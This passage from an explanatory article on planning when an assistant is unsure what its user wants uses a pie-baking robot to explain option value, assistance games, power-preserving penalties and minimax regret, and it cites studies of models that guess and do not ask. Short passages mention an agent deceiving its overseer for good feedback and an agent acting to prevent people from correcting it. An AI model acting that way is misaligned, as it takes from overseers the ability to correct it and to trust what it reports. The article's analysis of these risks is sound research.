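- The fact "the person wants apple" has an unknown initial value. If it is false, the person wants cherry.
- The goal is "the person has the pie they want".
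- Serving an apple pie achieves the goal if the person wants apple, and serving a cherry pie achieves it if they don't.
- The action "ask" reveals whether the person wants apple and changes nothing else. Its precondition is that the person is at home.

Treating a question as an observation has a precedent in robotics. PACO-PLUS, a research project on robots that learn and communicate, planned dialogue by modelling a robot's utterances as actions that gather information.

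A planner like C-Buridan would start from the goal and add "serve the pie", which requires a baked apple pie if the person wants apple. Baking requires a filled crust, and filling requires dough. This covers only one of the two possibilities, so the planner would also add "fill with cherry" for the other. There is only one batch of dough, and each filling would use it up, so the two filling steps threaten each other. Since no ordering of the two steps resolves this, the planner would restrict each filling to one answer and place "ask" before both.

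Because making the dough doesn't depend on the answer or conflict with either filling, it stays in the part of the plan that both branches share. It can come before or after the question, so the robot can make the dough while its owner is still at the office. After the answer, the plan branches for the filling, and the branches can rejoin for baking.

*Planning with Incomplete Information* treats planning as a search through belief states, each of which is the set of states that the agent considers possible. The robot starts with two states, one in which the person wants apple and one in which they want cherry. Making dough adds dough to both. Asking the person divides the set, and from then on the robot can plan for one state at a time. The common beginning of the plan is everything the robot does before it asks.

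This encoding therefore gives a mechanical way to look for reward-robust actions. The planner puts the two fillings in separate branches because they conflict, and it keeps the dough outside the branches because nothing forces it into one. It does this without a special rule such as "start with what every candidate reward favours".

The painted part shows that a step shared by every branch can destroy the evidence needed to choose between them. Suppose the robot can't ask which pie its owner wants, but the owner has left the fruit for it on the counter. The robot has to clear the counter to roll out the dough for either pie, and if it does so before looking, it loses the clue. A rule of starting with the work common to both pies would have the robot clear the counter first, but a planner that represents what the robot can observe will have it look first.

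Writing a separate branch for every answer becomes impractical when there are many candidates, and no contingent planner could do it for every possible house in the Minecraft task. Some problems allow a shorter plan that uses a run-time variable, which stands for a value the agent will learn during execution. Pryor and Collins describe this as a least-commitment approach to variables. An earlier section left the filling as ?f, and POP had to replace it with some fruit before returning the plan. As a run-time variable, ?f can stay in the finished plan, which then reads "ask which fruit, fill with ?f, bake" for any number of fruits. This works only if the answer changes nothing else in the plan. If apples need peeling and cherries need pitting, the plan needs branches again.

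### What the encoding leaves out

This encoding treats a pie as either the one the person wants or a failure, so a person who slightly prefers apple looks the same as one who is allergic to cherries. A step shared by both branches is part of a workable plan for each pie, but it need not be a best next step under every candidate reward function. For example, a plain crust may reach the goal in both branches even if apple pie is best with a butter crust and cherry pie with an almond crust.

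These planners also don't consider how undesirable each action is. With two batches of dough and both kinds of fruit, a conformant planner can achieve the goal by baking two pies without asking. In an example from Pryor and Collins, Pat needs $50 for a bet and can either ask a friend, who may refuse, or rob a shop, which they stipulate is certain to work. A planner that tries to avoid branches chooses the robbery. It would need estimates of how undesirable each action is to prefer asking the friend first.

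The time lost by waiting is a special case. Suppose the owner will answer in an hour, and dough, filling and baking take an hour each. The pie is ready after three hours if the robot makes the dough while it waits, and after four if it does nothing until the answer arrives. The planner left the dough and the question unordered, so both executions follow the same plan and reach the goal, and nothing in the encoding favors the faster one.

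C-Buridan can take probabilities into account. If the person wants apple with probability 0.85 and the plan must succeed with probability at least 0.8, baking an apple pie without asking is good enough. Raising the threshold to 0.9 makes the planner add the question, whether asking takes a moment or wakes someone at night. Boutilier and colleagues distinguish between guaranteeing a goal, reaching it with sufficient probability, and maximizing a measure of how good the results are. Only the last lets a planner weigh the burden of asking against the value of the answer, which the next section covers.

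A wrong guess about a preference can also be harder to notice than a wrong guess about the world. If the robot in the toolbox experiment guesses a bolt's size wrongly, the wrench doesn't fit. But if a robot bakes a cherry pie for an owner who wanted apple, nothing goes wrong in the kitchen that would let it notice the mistake.

### Planning for users whose wishes are unclear

The Internet softbot, a software assistant from the early 1990s, had to handle imprecise requests. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) discusses the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU". There may be several Mitchells at Carnegie Mellon University, but asking the user every time would be annoying, especially when a surname is so rare that only one person could be meant. The softbot therefore looks up everyone there with that name first and asks the user only if it finds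 more than one.

Without "at CMU", the same approach could mean searching the whole internet for people called Mitchell. The softbot therefore estimates how much effort it would take to find the answer itself. If the effort is high, it asks the user for a workplace, city or field of interest. Etzioni and Weld describe this as weighing the effort of a search against the nuisance of "pestering the human with questions". The planners in the previous sections have no equivalent to this rough comparison between two ways of learning what someone means.

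The softbot, however, settled which Mitchell the user meant before it planned the delivery, so it did not use the waiting time for shared work. It could have converted the memos to a suitable format before asking, since any Mitchell would need to be able to read them. Shah criticized the same separation of clarification and planning into two modules in the pie example.

Another approach is to offer the user a choice of complete plans. *Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences* (Nguyen, Do, Gerevini and colleagues, 2012) considers users who have told the planner little or nothing about what they like. If the user has said nothing, the planner looks for a set of plans that differ as much as possible in their actions, their causal links or the states they pass through, in the hope that one will be close to what the user wants.

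Sometimes the planner knows that the user cares about time and money but not how much each one matters. Nguyen and colleagues then represent the unknown trade-off by a weight *w* between 0 and 1, with a probability distribution *h*(*w*), and score a set of plans *P* by

∫ *h*(*w*) · min over *p* in *P* of [*w* · time(*p*) + (1 − *w*) · cost(*p*)] d*w*.

For each possible weight, the formula scores the plan that a user with that weight would choose, then averages these scores over the weights. A lower score is better. Suppose that flying takes 1 unit of time and costs 5, the train takes 5 and costs 1, and every weight is equally likely. Either plan alone scores 3, and the two together score 2. Adding a bus that takes 3 and costs 3 doesn't improve the set, because no user would strictly prefer it to both of the others.

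Letting the user choose among different plans handles degrees of preference, which the hidden fact could not. But the user chooses before any action is taken, so there is no reason to look for actions that could start before the choice. Maximizing the differences between plans can even select against such actions. If two pie plans begin with the same dough, for example, a measure that compares actions rates them as more alike.

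Pozanco, E-Martín, Fernández and Borrajo (2019), in *Finding Centroids and Minimum Covering States in Planning*, look instead for a good state to be in when there are several possible goals. A centroid is a state with the smallest average distance to the goals, and a minimum covering state has the smallest distance to whichever goal is farthest away. Suppose a robot will have to deliver a parcel to room 0, 1 or 10 along a corridor. Room 1 is the centroid because its distances to the three goals, 1, 0 and 9, have the lowest average. Room 5 is the minimum covering state because no goal is more than five rooms away, and every other room is farther than that from at least one goal.

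A robot that moves towards such a state prepares for a goal it doesn't yet know, as does one that makes dough before it knows the filling. Making dough brings the robot one step closer to either pie, but moving can take it farther from its goal. If the robot in the corridor starts in room 5 and moves towards room 1, it gets closer to two of the rooms and farther from room 10. The move helps on average but is a mistake if the parcel is for room 10, so it is a bet on the likely goals and not a reward-robust action.

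## Calculating when to postpone a choice that depends on the reward

A robot that treats a preference as a hidden fact can find a plan that works for either pie, but it can't tell whether waiting for the owner's answer is worth the delay. To decide, it needs to know how good each outcome is, how likely each candidate reward function is, and how bad an hour of waiting is.

### The pie in numbers

Suppose the right filling is worth 10 to the owner and the wrong one is worth 2, minus 1 for each hour until the pie is done. The robot gives apple a probability of 0.6 and cherry 0.4. Dough, filling and baking take an hour each. To begin with, assume the robot can't change the filling after starting to make it.

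If the robot guesses, it should guess apple. The pie is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on average, or 3.8 after subtracting 3 for the three hours of work. Guessing cherry gives 2.2.

Now suppose the owner will name a filling at hour 1. The robot can do nothing until then, or it can make the dough:

| Plan | Pie ready | Expected worth | Total after the cost of time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Guess apple | hour 3 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
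| Do nothing until the answer | hour 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Make the dough, then use the answer | hour 3 | 10 | 7 |

Making the dough first scores 1 point more than doing nothing because it saves an hour. It scores 3.2 points more than guessing apple, because the guess has a 40% chance of being wrong and a wrong filling loses 8 points (0.4 × 8 = 3.2).

If the answer comes later, at hour *t*, the dough is ready and the pie takes two more hours, so the total is 10 − (*t* + 2) = 8 − *t*. At *t* = 4.2, this equals the 3.8 from guessing, so the robot should wait for any answer due before hour 4.2.

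A second robot, which can't start until it knows the filling, finishes an hour later than the first and gets 7 − *t*. It should guess if the answer is due after hour 3.2. If the owner will be home at hour 4, the first robot should wait, because waiting gets it 4 and guessing gets it 3.8. The second should guess, because waiting would get it only 3. Doing work that suits both pies can therefore make an answer worth waiting for.

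Often the robot doesn't know when the answer will come. Suppose that once the dough is ready, the answer arrives with probability *p* at the end of each hour. The average wait is 1/*p* hours, and filling and baking take two more, so waiting is worth 8 − 1/*p* from that point on. Guessing apple is worth 6.8 − 2 = 4.8. Waiting is better if 1/*p* is less than 3.2, so *p* must be greater than 0.3125.

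Since *p* is the same every hour, a robot that has already waited three hours faces the same comparison as one that has just finished the dough. The robot should therefore either guess immediately or wait until it gets an answer. Waiting for a while and then giving up would make sense only if the chance of an answer fell over time.

The same 3.2 limits how much trouble the robot should cause by asking. If the owner is asleep upstairs and would answer immediately, the robot should ask only if the trouble of being woken is less than 3.2 for the owner. The answer is worth less as the robot becomes more certain. With a probability of 0.9 for apple, it is worth 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, which is too little to justify even an hour's delay.

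These figures change if the robot can set a finished filling aside before baking. Suppose the answer comes at hour 2. The robot makes the dough in the first hour and an apple filling in the second. With probability 0.6 it can bake immediately, for a total of 7. Otherwise it makes a cherry filling and finishes an hour later, for a total of 6. The average is 6.6, compared with 6 if it does nothing in the second hour. Making the apple filling early is better than waiting as long as wasting the apples reduces the total by less than 1.5, because the robot wastes them only 40% of the time.

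Making the apple filling is not a reward-robust action, because a robot that knew its owner wanted cherry would never do it. If a rule allowed only reward-robust actions before the answer, this robot would sit idle for an hour and lose up to 0.6.

### Where the idea of option value comes from

Option value is the expected gain from being able to choose after more is known. In the pie example it is 3.2, before subtracting the loss from waiting. The idea comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it undeveloped. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

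Suppose a dam would bring a net benefit of 10 if people don't care much about the valley, and a net loss of 8 if they do. The two cases are equally likely. On average the dam brings a benefit of 1, so a planner who looks only at this average builds it. But suppose that in a year the planner will know what people want, and that the delay causes a loss of 2. Waiting then gives an average benefit of 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3, because the planner builds the dam only if people don't care much about the valley.

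Henry showed that replacing uncertain benefits with their averages biases decisions towards the irreversible option. Arrow and Fisher showed that a correction is needed even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The planner above prefers to wait only because waiting has a higher expected benefit.

A pie robot makes Henry's mistake if it averages its two candidate reward functions and then plans as though it will learn nothing more. On average, an apple filling is worth 6.8 and a cherry filling 5.2, so the robot makes the apple filling immediately.

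### Assistance games

An assistance game lets a robot avoid this mistake because the planning problem includes the person and what they may later reveal about the reward function that they and the robot share. The robot must choose a policy with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the candidate reward functions and over what may happen under each. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the robot's score depends on the true reward function and not on the person's feedback, so the robot gains nothing by deceiving the person into giving good feedback.

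*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Shah and colleagues, compares assistance games with a two-module design in which one module learns the reward and the other acts on it. Shah told TalkRL that merging the modules brings three benefits. One is that the agent can plan around a future answer, as in the pie crust example.

The robot can also restrict its questions to those that matter for what it's going to do. A household robot built only to learn its owner's reward function might ask when they like to eat dinner, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would hide if aliens arrived from Mars, because all of these answers are part of the reward function. A robot that also plans its own actions can predict that the question about aliens is unlikely to matter, and postpone it until their arrival looks likely.

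The third benefit is that the robot can learn from a person's actions while it helps with the same task. Shah describes a robot that begins by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, an obvious thing to do. When it sees someone gathering the ingredients for a pie, it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A system that keeps learning and acting separate could help only the next time, after watching the whole pie being made.

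These benefits disappear if all the communication has to happen before any of the work. Shah and colleagues found that this two-phase assistance game is equivalent to learning a reward function first and then maximizing the expected reward. So the advantage comes from being able to mix communication and work. Uncertainty about the reward is not enough to produce it, because the two-module system can also assign a probability to each candidate reward function.

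Shah adds that the paper is about whether agents' optimal behaviour in the mathematical model is what people want. It doesn't address how to get a real system to behave that way, which is a separate problem for assistants that learn their behaviour through training.

Computing the optimal behaviour can be very hard. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied an assistant that can see everything except the user's goal. They proved that deciding whether the assistant can achieve a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has only one possible outcome. Their proof relies on a user whose actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Real users usually reveal their goals sooner, so Fern and colleagues looked for approximations that work in those cases.

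One of these scores an action *a* by calculating its value for each possible goal *g*, as if the assistant knew that goal, and averaging the results:

score(*a*) = Σ *P*(*g*) · value of *a* if the goal is *g*

Under this rule, making the dough for the pie scores 7 and doing nothing scores 6. The rule therefore selects the reward-robust action first, though it contains no instruction to look for one.

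Once the dough is ready, an apple filling scores 4.8 and waiting another hour scores 7, so the rule selects waiting. If no answer comes, the scores are the same an hour later, and the rule selects waiting again. This would happen even if the chance of an answer were one in a hundred, because scoring each goal as if it were known amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. For the same reason, the rule assigns no benefit to asking.

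Fern and colleagues point out that the rule doesn't value information and often prefers doing nothing when the goal is very unclear. In their setting, doing nothing is usually harmless because the user keeps working towards the goal and reveals more about it with each action. But the owner of the pie is at the office and does neither. Searching a few steps ahead before applying the rule can correct its choices, and Fern and colleagues suggest this for assistants that can ask questions. In their experiments, which didn't include questions, the extra search helped only slightly and took much more computation.

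One experiment shows a case where the assistant should never wait. A user walks through a grid of rooms to fetch wood, food or gold and has to open a door at every step. The assistant can open one door in advance. If it picks the wrong one, the user opens another, just as they would have without help. A wrong guess leaves the user no worse off, so the assistant always guesses.

For a broader class of problems in which an assistant's help can't make things worse, Fern and colleagues found a simple strategy that limits the total loss compared with an assistant that knows the goal. The limit grows with the logarithm of the number of goals, so doubling the number of goals adds only a fixed amount to it. Postponement is valuable only when a wrong guess does lasting harm, as when a pie has already been filled and baked.

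The person in an assistance game can also make the problem easier by choosing informative actions. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is a major difference from older methods, which treat the person's behaviour as a demonstration of how to do the task. A person who knows the robot is watching might put the cherries next to the bowl before leaving for work. But the robot has to interpret the signal as intended. Hadfield-Menell describes a setting in which the person and robot can learn as well as possible if they use actions as a shared code, but arbitrarily badly if their codes differ.

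### When the whole reward arrives at once

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) describe a simpler game, which they call a delayed specification assistance game. The person reveals the complete reward function at a random time. Until then, the agent learns nothing about the reward function, and its actions don't affect when the person reveals it.

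Once the agent learns the true reward function, it should follow the best policy for that function. The remaining problem is to choose its prefix policy, which determines what it does until then. Turner and colleagues give the examples of a restaurant that doesn't know what its next customers will order, and an Uber driver who has no passenger and waits within easy reach of many likely ones.

They proved that a prefix policy's value consists of two parts. The formula uses a discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1, which makes a reward *i* steps from now count only *γ*^*i* as much as a reward now. If the answer comes at time *t*, then

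value = (1 − *γ*) · E[Σ *γ*^*i* · *R̄*(*sᵢ*)] + E[*γ*^(*t*+1) · POWER(*sₜ*)]

E stands for an average over everything the agent doesn't know, including *t*. The sum runs over the states *sᵢ* that the agent visits up to time *t*, and *R̄* is the average of the candidate reward functions. The second part depends on where the agent is when the answer comes.

POWER measures how well placed the agent is, on average, to pursue whichever reward function turns out to be true:

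POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) · E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R* is a candidate reward function and *V*(*s*) is the highest discounted total reward the agent could get under *R*, starting from *s*. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. The factor in front puts POWER on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

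The calculation has two parts because the agent knows more after the answer arrives. Before then, its path can't depend on which reward function is true, so only the average reward along that path matters. Afterward, the agent can choose a different path for each reward function, so the calculation averages the best value achievable under each one. Henry's mistaken planner uses the average reward even after the answer arrives.

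In a simplified version of the pie problem, the three states are plain dough, an apple pie and a cherry pie. In one step, the robot can turn the dough into either pie or leave it as it is. A pie lasts forever and earns 1 per step if it is the one the owner wants, and 0 otherwise. Dough earns 0. The discount factor *γ* is 0.9, and the probability that the owner wants apple is 0.6, as before.

From the dough, the robot can reach the right pie in one step under either reward function, so *V* is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 and POWER is 1. Once the robot has made an apple pie, *V* is 10 if the owner wants apple and 0 otherwise. POWER, which subtracts the current reward and averages over the reward functions, is 0.6 for the apple pie and 0.4 for a cherry pie. The average reward is 0 for dough, 0.6 for apple and 0.4 for cherry, so the robot has to give up some POWER to earn anything before the owner answers.

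### The same problem with the uncertainty removed

To calculate whether postponing the choice would yield more reward, the robot needs to know when it can expect to learn the reward. Turner and colleagues consider the case where it has the same probability *p* of learning this at every step. If the designers know only the average waiting time, they can set *p* to 1 divided by that average, which assumes the least about the timing beyond its average.

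Turner and colleagues proved that the best prefix policy is then the solution to an ordinary Markov decision process, with no hidden reward function. It has a new reward for each state,

*R′*(*s*) = (1 − *p*) · *R̄*(*s*) + *p* · E[*V*(*s*)],

and a new discount rate of (1 − *p*)*γ*.

Suppose the agent arrives in state *s* without having heard the answer. With probability *p* the answer comes now, and the agent can earn *V*(*s*) from there on. Otherwise it collects the average reward and continues. The discount rate includes an extra factor of 1 − *p* because the answer may arrive before later steps and end the prefix policy.

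For the dough, *R̄* is 0 and the average of *V* is 9, so *R′* = 9*p*. For the apple pie, *R̄* is 0.6 and the average of *V* is 6, so *R′* = 0.6 + 5.4*p*. The dough has the higher *R′* if *p* is greater than 1/6. The robot should therefore leave the dough plain if it expects an answer in fewer than six steps on average, and make an apple pie otherwise. The earlier threshold of 0.3125 was different because the robot in that example lost a fixed amount of reward per hour, and even the wrong pie was worth something.

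The conversion also makes the problem easier to solve, because ordinary Markov decision processes have efficient solution methods, while problems with a hidden part of the state are PSPACE-hard in general. But it works only because the agent can't learn anything until the whole reward function arrives. If a person gathers ingredients or answers one question at a time, the agent gets partial information and has to track its changing probabilities again.

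The calculation also assumes that the agent can't influence when it learns the reward. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent with that influence may try to prevent people from correcting it, so preserving the agent's options isn't always good for the people it serves.

### What happens when an answer is unlikely

Turner and colleagues also give a second form of this result, which compares the agent with a baseline such as doing nothing. The agent receives the average reward in each state, minus a penalty for how much worse its future options are than they would have been under the baseline:

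average reward − (*p*/(1 − *p*)) · (average *V* under the baseline − average *V* now)

The weight *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds that the answer arrives at a given step. It is 1 when *p* is 0.5, about 0.11 when *p* is 0.1, and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01. As *p* approaches 0, so does the weight the agent gives to its options.

In the pie problem, doing nothing keeps the average *V* at 9. Making an apple pie lowers it by 3, to 6, but earns an average of 0.6 per step. The robot should therefore wait if 3 times the weight is more than 0.6. This requires a weight above 0.2, which again means that *p* must exceed 1/6. With *p* = 0.01, the penalty is only about 0.03, so the robot should make the apple pie.

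*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. The thesis says that *p*/(1 − *p*) tends to infinity as *p* tends to 0, and suggests that an agent becomes more conservative when it expects a later correction. The limit is an arithmetic error, and the conclusion also contradicts an earlier passage in the thesis, which correctly says that if the expected correction time goes to infinity, the agent can't do better than maximizing the average reward. The article by Turner and colleagues includes the formula and the earlier passage but not the mistaken one.

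In this model, an agent is cautious because it expects to learn the true reward function soon enough to use it. Uncertainty about the reward is not enough by itself. An agent that is very unsure what people want, but doesn't expect to find out, acts on its best guess.

How soon the answer must come for waiting to be worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With *γ* = 0.996 instead of 0.9, future losses from a permanent wrong pie count for more, so the robot should keep its dough plain for any *p* above about 0.006, even if the answer takes 160 steps on average. Turner and colleagues show that at *γ* = 1, where the distant future counts as much as the present, rewards before the answer stop mattering and only POWER counts. A small *p* makes the agent commit early only if *p* is small compared with 1 − *γ*.

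### Testing an agent that preserves its abilities

Calculating POWER requires a list of candidate reward functions and their probabilities, which designers seldom have. Attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner developed with other colleagues, replaces them with randomly generated reward functions. The designers specify a task and penalize any action that changes how well the agent could pursue the random goals. For an action *a* in state *s*, the agent receives

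task reward − (*λ*/*n*) · Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, do nothing)|

where *n* is the number of random reward functions and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. *Qᵢ* is the highest total that the agent could still achieve under the *i*th random reward function after taking the action. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many random goals will also stay able to pursue the one its designers meant.

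This resembles the penalty in the delayed specification game, but the game rewards gains in ability, while attainable utility preservation penalizes both gains and losses because it uses the absolute value. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived the method as a solution to the game.

They used the game to grade the method instead, in two small grid worlds. In Options, a crate stands between the agent and its goal, and pushing the crate down into a corner is irreversible. In Damage, a person walks back and forth across the agent's route, and the agent should avoid bumping into them. In each world, an ordinary agent maximizes a task reward for being at the goal. A second agent has the same task reward plus the penalty, calculated with 20 random reward functions.

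Both agents acted for ten steps. Turner and colleagues then imagined that someone revealed the true reward function, and added what the agent had earned under it so far to the most it could earn from its current position. They repeated this for several held-out reward functions that neither agent had seen. The numbers below are the score of the agent with the penalty minus the score of the ordinary agent:

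| Held-out reward functions | Options | Damage |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 random ones: share with a higher score | 78% | 49% |
| 1,000 random ones: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random ones: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| 1 for being at the goal, −2 for the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The same reward function with its signs reversed | −2 | −20 |

On this scale, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 250, so a mean difference of 15.59 is a modest gain and 1.22 is a very small one. In Damage, the penalty helped slightly less than half the time, but some of the gains were large enough to pull the mean above zero. Turner and colleagues don't know why the two worlds differ.

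The differences of 472 and 495 are close to 500, the total loss from incurring a penalty of 2 forever. They are weak evidence for the method, since Turner and colleagues note that it was designed to pass exactly these cases. The last row is more informative. The signs are reversed, so the designers want the side effect, and the cautious agent has wasted ten steps by not causing it. It loses only 2 or 20 points because it can still cause the side effect after hearing the answer, whereas the ordinary agent can't undo the side effect once it has caused it.

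The random reward functions are also a favourable test, because Turner and colleagues drew them from the same distribution as the 20 that the agent was trained to preserve, with an independent value between 0 and 1 for each state. People's wishes have more structure. Someone who cares about an unbroken vase cares about it in every state where it could break, and the experiment doesn't show how well preserving random goals would protect such a wish. The agent also behaved the same way under a variant of the penalty without the absolute value, so results from these two worlds can't show whether penalizing gains in ability is a good idea.

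### Choosing without probabilities

The pie calculations all used a probability of 0.6 for apple. A robot in a new household may have no basis for such a number and may know only which reward functions are possible.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use a rule called minimax regret for this situation. The regret of a policy under a reward function is the difference between what the policy earns and what the best policy for that reward function would earn. If *f* is the robot's policy, *g* is any other policy and *r* is a reward function, then

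regret(*f*, *r*) = max over *g* of [value of *g* under *r* − value of *f* under *r*].

The robot finds each policy's largest regret across all possible reward functions and picks the policy for which this is smallest. Whatever the true reward function is, no other policy could have done better by more than that amount. The statistician Leonard Savage originally suggested the rule, though without endorsing it.

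A robot that knew the pie's filling from the start would get 7. Guessing apple gives 7 or −1, so its largest regret is 8, and the same is true of guessing cherry. If the robot tosses a coin, its expected regret is 4 under either reward function. Making the dough and waiting until hour *t* for the answer gives 8 − *t* in both cases, a regret of *t* − 1. Waiting is therefore better than tossing a coin if the answer comes before hour 5. This is the same threshold as for a robot that considers apple and cherry equally likely, whereas a probability of 0.6 gave 4.2.

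Making the dough adds nothing to the regret, because a robot that knew the filling would make it too. If every action in a policy were reward-robust, the policy's largest regret would be zero.

An older rule, maximin, selects the policy with the best worst-case value. It can be too cautious because it concentrates on reward functions under which nothing the robot does is worth much. Suppose one candidate reward function makes apple worth 1 and cherry 0, and another makes apple worth 2 and cherry 10. Under maximin, the robot picks apple, which is worth at least 1. But it gives up 8 if the second candidate is true, whereas picking cherry would give up at most 1. Under minimax regret, the robot therefore picks cherry, or picks it with probability 8/9 if it can randomize.

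Regret is harder to compute than maximin. For maximin, a program can work backward from the last step, considering the worst case at each one. Doing the same for regret would let the imaginary opponent change the reward function from one step to the next. Regan and Boutilier keep the reward function fixed by alternating between two calculations. One finds the best policy against a short list of reward functions, and the other looks for a reward function that gives that policy higher regret. The program adds that function to the list and repeats both calculations until it can't find another. The second calculation can be slow because it involves a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action, so they also tested a faster approximation.

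A program can also use the regret to choose its questions. Regan and Boutilier's program asks questions of the form "Is this worth at least *b*?", and each answer narrows the range of possible rewards. Suppose each filling could be worth anything from 2 to 10, so a robot that picks apple could lose up to 8. If the owner confirms that apple is worth at least 6, the robot could lose at most 4. The program looks for questions whose answers could reduce the maximum regret, so it has no reason to ask about anything irrelevant to the policies under consideration.

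This qualifies one of the benefits that Shah attributes to assistance games. A system that asks all its questions before it acts can still ask relevant ones if it chooses them by looking at the plans they could affect. However, it can't make the dough while it waits for the replies.

Ignoring known probabilities can make the robot wait too long. If the owner has chosen apple 99 times out of 100, an answer is worth only 0.01 × 8 = 0.08, so a robot that maximizes expected reward will wait no more than about five minutes for it after the dough is ready. A robot that uses minimax regret gives cherry the same weight as apple and will wait up to four hours.

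## Where least commitment misleads under reward uncertainty

A partial-order planner and an assistant that doesn't know its owner's wishes can both plan to make the pie dough first and leave the filling undecided. But some of the reasons this works for the planner don't apply to the assistant. An assistant that copies a planner too closely may keep thinking when it should ask its owner, or protect its own options in ways that leave other people worse off.

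### Thinking longer doesn't reveal a preference

POP can settle the order of two block moves by computing for longer, but a robot can't work out which pie its owner wants that way.

Language models trained to reason at length often keep reasoning when a question lacks the information needed to answer it, as Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They tested seven of these models on incomplete questions, such as school maths problems with one number removed. The prompt warned the models that something might be missing, and the right response was to point out the gap, ask about it or decline to answer. All seven did worse on these questions than on answerable ones, and they probably reasoned for longer on them. People in a comparison group took about equally long on both kinds. Versions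 of the models without the extra training in reasoning were better at recognizing when not to answer.

The missing information typically came up within the first quarter of the models' reasoning, but they continued without it. Some assumed a typical value, such as a common number of students on a campus. A pie-making robot would do the same if it reached for the apples because most people like apple pie.

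Tsvilodub and colleagues retrained four models with a reward that penalizes this:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 · correct − 0.5 · (*n* − *k*)/*n*

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. A model that notices the gap in sentence 5 of 20 and then responds correctly earns 0.625 instead of 1. The retrained models recognized unanswerable questions 14.7% better on average, with 44% less reasoning and only a small loss of accuracy on answerable questions. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to the strongest models.

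Agents built on larger models can have a similar problem. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), agents that research a topic and write a report received queries missing key details. Most often they answered without noticing the gaps. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued instead of asking. Stating the assumption didn't reliably improve the answer.

An assistant can still use thinking to work out which answers would change its plan, as the pie robot did when it calculated that knowing the filling was worth 3.2. It may also find the answer in evidence it already has, such as fruit left on the counter. Once it has used that evidence, it needs new information, which may not exist. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tests models only on problems with an obtainable answer, but acknowledges that in practice some information gaps cannot be closed with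 any available evidence.

Sometimes even the person doesn't know yet what they prefer. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, which affects where the boots are safe to use. Asking this person which depth they prefer is pointless until someone explains what lug depth is. In a study of 25 people shopping for a sweater, every participant needed examples or an explanation before they could state a preference about at least one feature. Participants then formed a preference in 85% of cases when given examples and 75% when given explanations.

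Saracay and colleagues also tested five leading models of the time with simulated shoppers who formed preferences in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start. When it had to help the shopper form them over five turns of conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. Newer models may do better. A robot that only waits for such a person to answer could wait indefinitely, so it might do better to offer a taste of each filling.

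### Undoing an action in the world

A planner that picks the wrong action deletes it from the plan and tries another. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider what happens when users change their instructions while an agent is working, and point out that better planning can't unsend an email. They sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, such as reading a file; those the agent can undo exactly; those it can only compensate for, such as a booking with a cancellation fee; and those it can neither undo nor compensate for.

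When the agent receives a new instruction, it returns to the point just before the first action in the last two classes that conflicts with that instruction. Suppose it has researched caterers, ordered food and sent invitations, and the user then mentions that the guests are vegetarian. The agent keeps its research, cancels the order and replans from there. It also withdraws the invitations, because the rule undoes everything after the first conflict.

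In 1,008 simulated runs, this did about as well as starting from scratch and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. But it can't avoid the cancellation fee. Zhai and colleagues conclude that only changing the available actions can reduce such costs, for example by making more actions reversible or leaving the irreversible ones until later.

Whether an agent can undo an action may also change after it acts, because other people may act in the meantime. In experiments with files, databases and web browsers, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) found that recovery depends on what the agent saved beforehand and what has changed since. If an agent overwrites a file and the user then edits it, restoring the old copy destroys the user's edits too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a way to undo bad decisions in only 27 of 435 works. Methods for reversing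 outside effects, such as payments, were even rarer.

An assistant may not always do better by postponing irreversible actions for longer than a planner would, even if the person may change their mind. *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal* (Mayer, 2024) tested a version of this situation in small games with two or four locations. The goal moved from time to time, and the robot could permanently remove a way of getting from one location to another. When the human acted randomly or only approximately optimally, the robot took more of these irreversible actions the more often the goal moved, but it rarely took any when the human acted optimally.

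One possible explanation is that information about a moving goal goes out of date. Suppose the goal is in one of two rooms and switches rooms with probability *q* at every step. A one-step-old clue to its location is still right with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* is 0.1, the robot gains a lot from being able to reach either room. If *q* is 0.5, the clue is no better than a guess, and the robot loses nothing by closing off one room. This would fit the earlier result that an agent protects its options only if it expects to learn the reward soon enough to use it. However, the games are tiny and the explanation is untested.

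### Reward functions missing from the list

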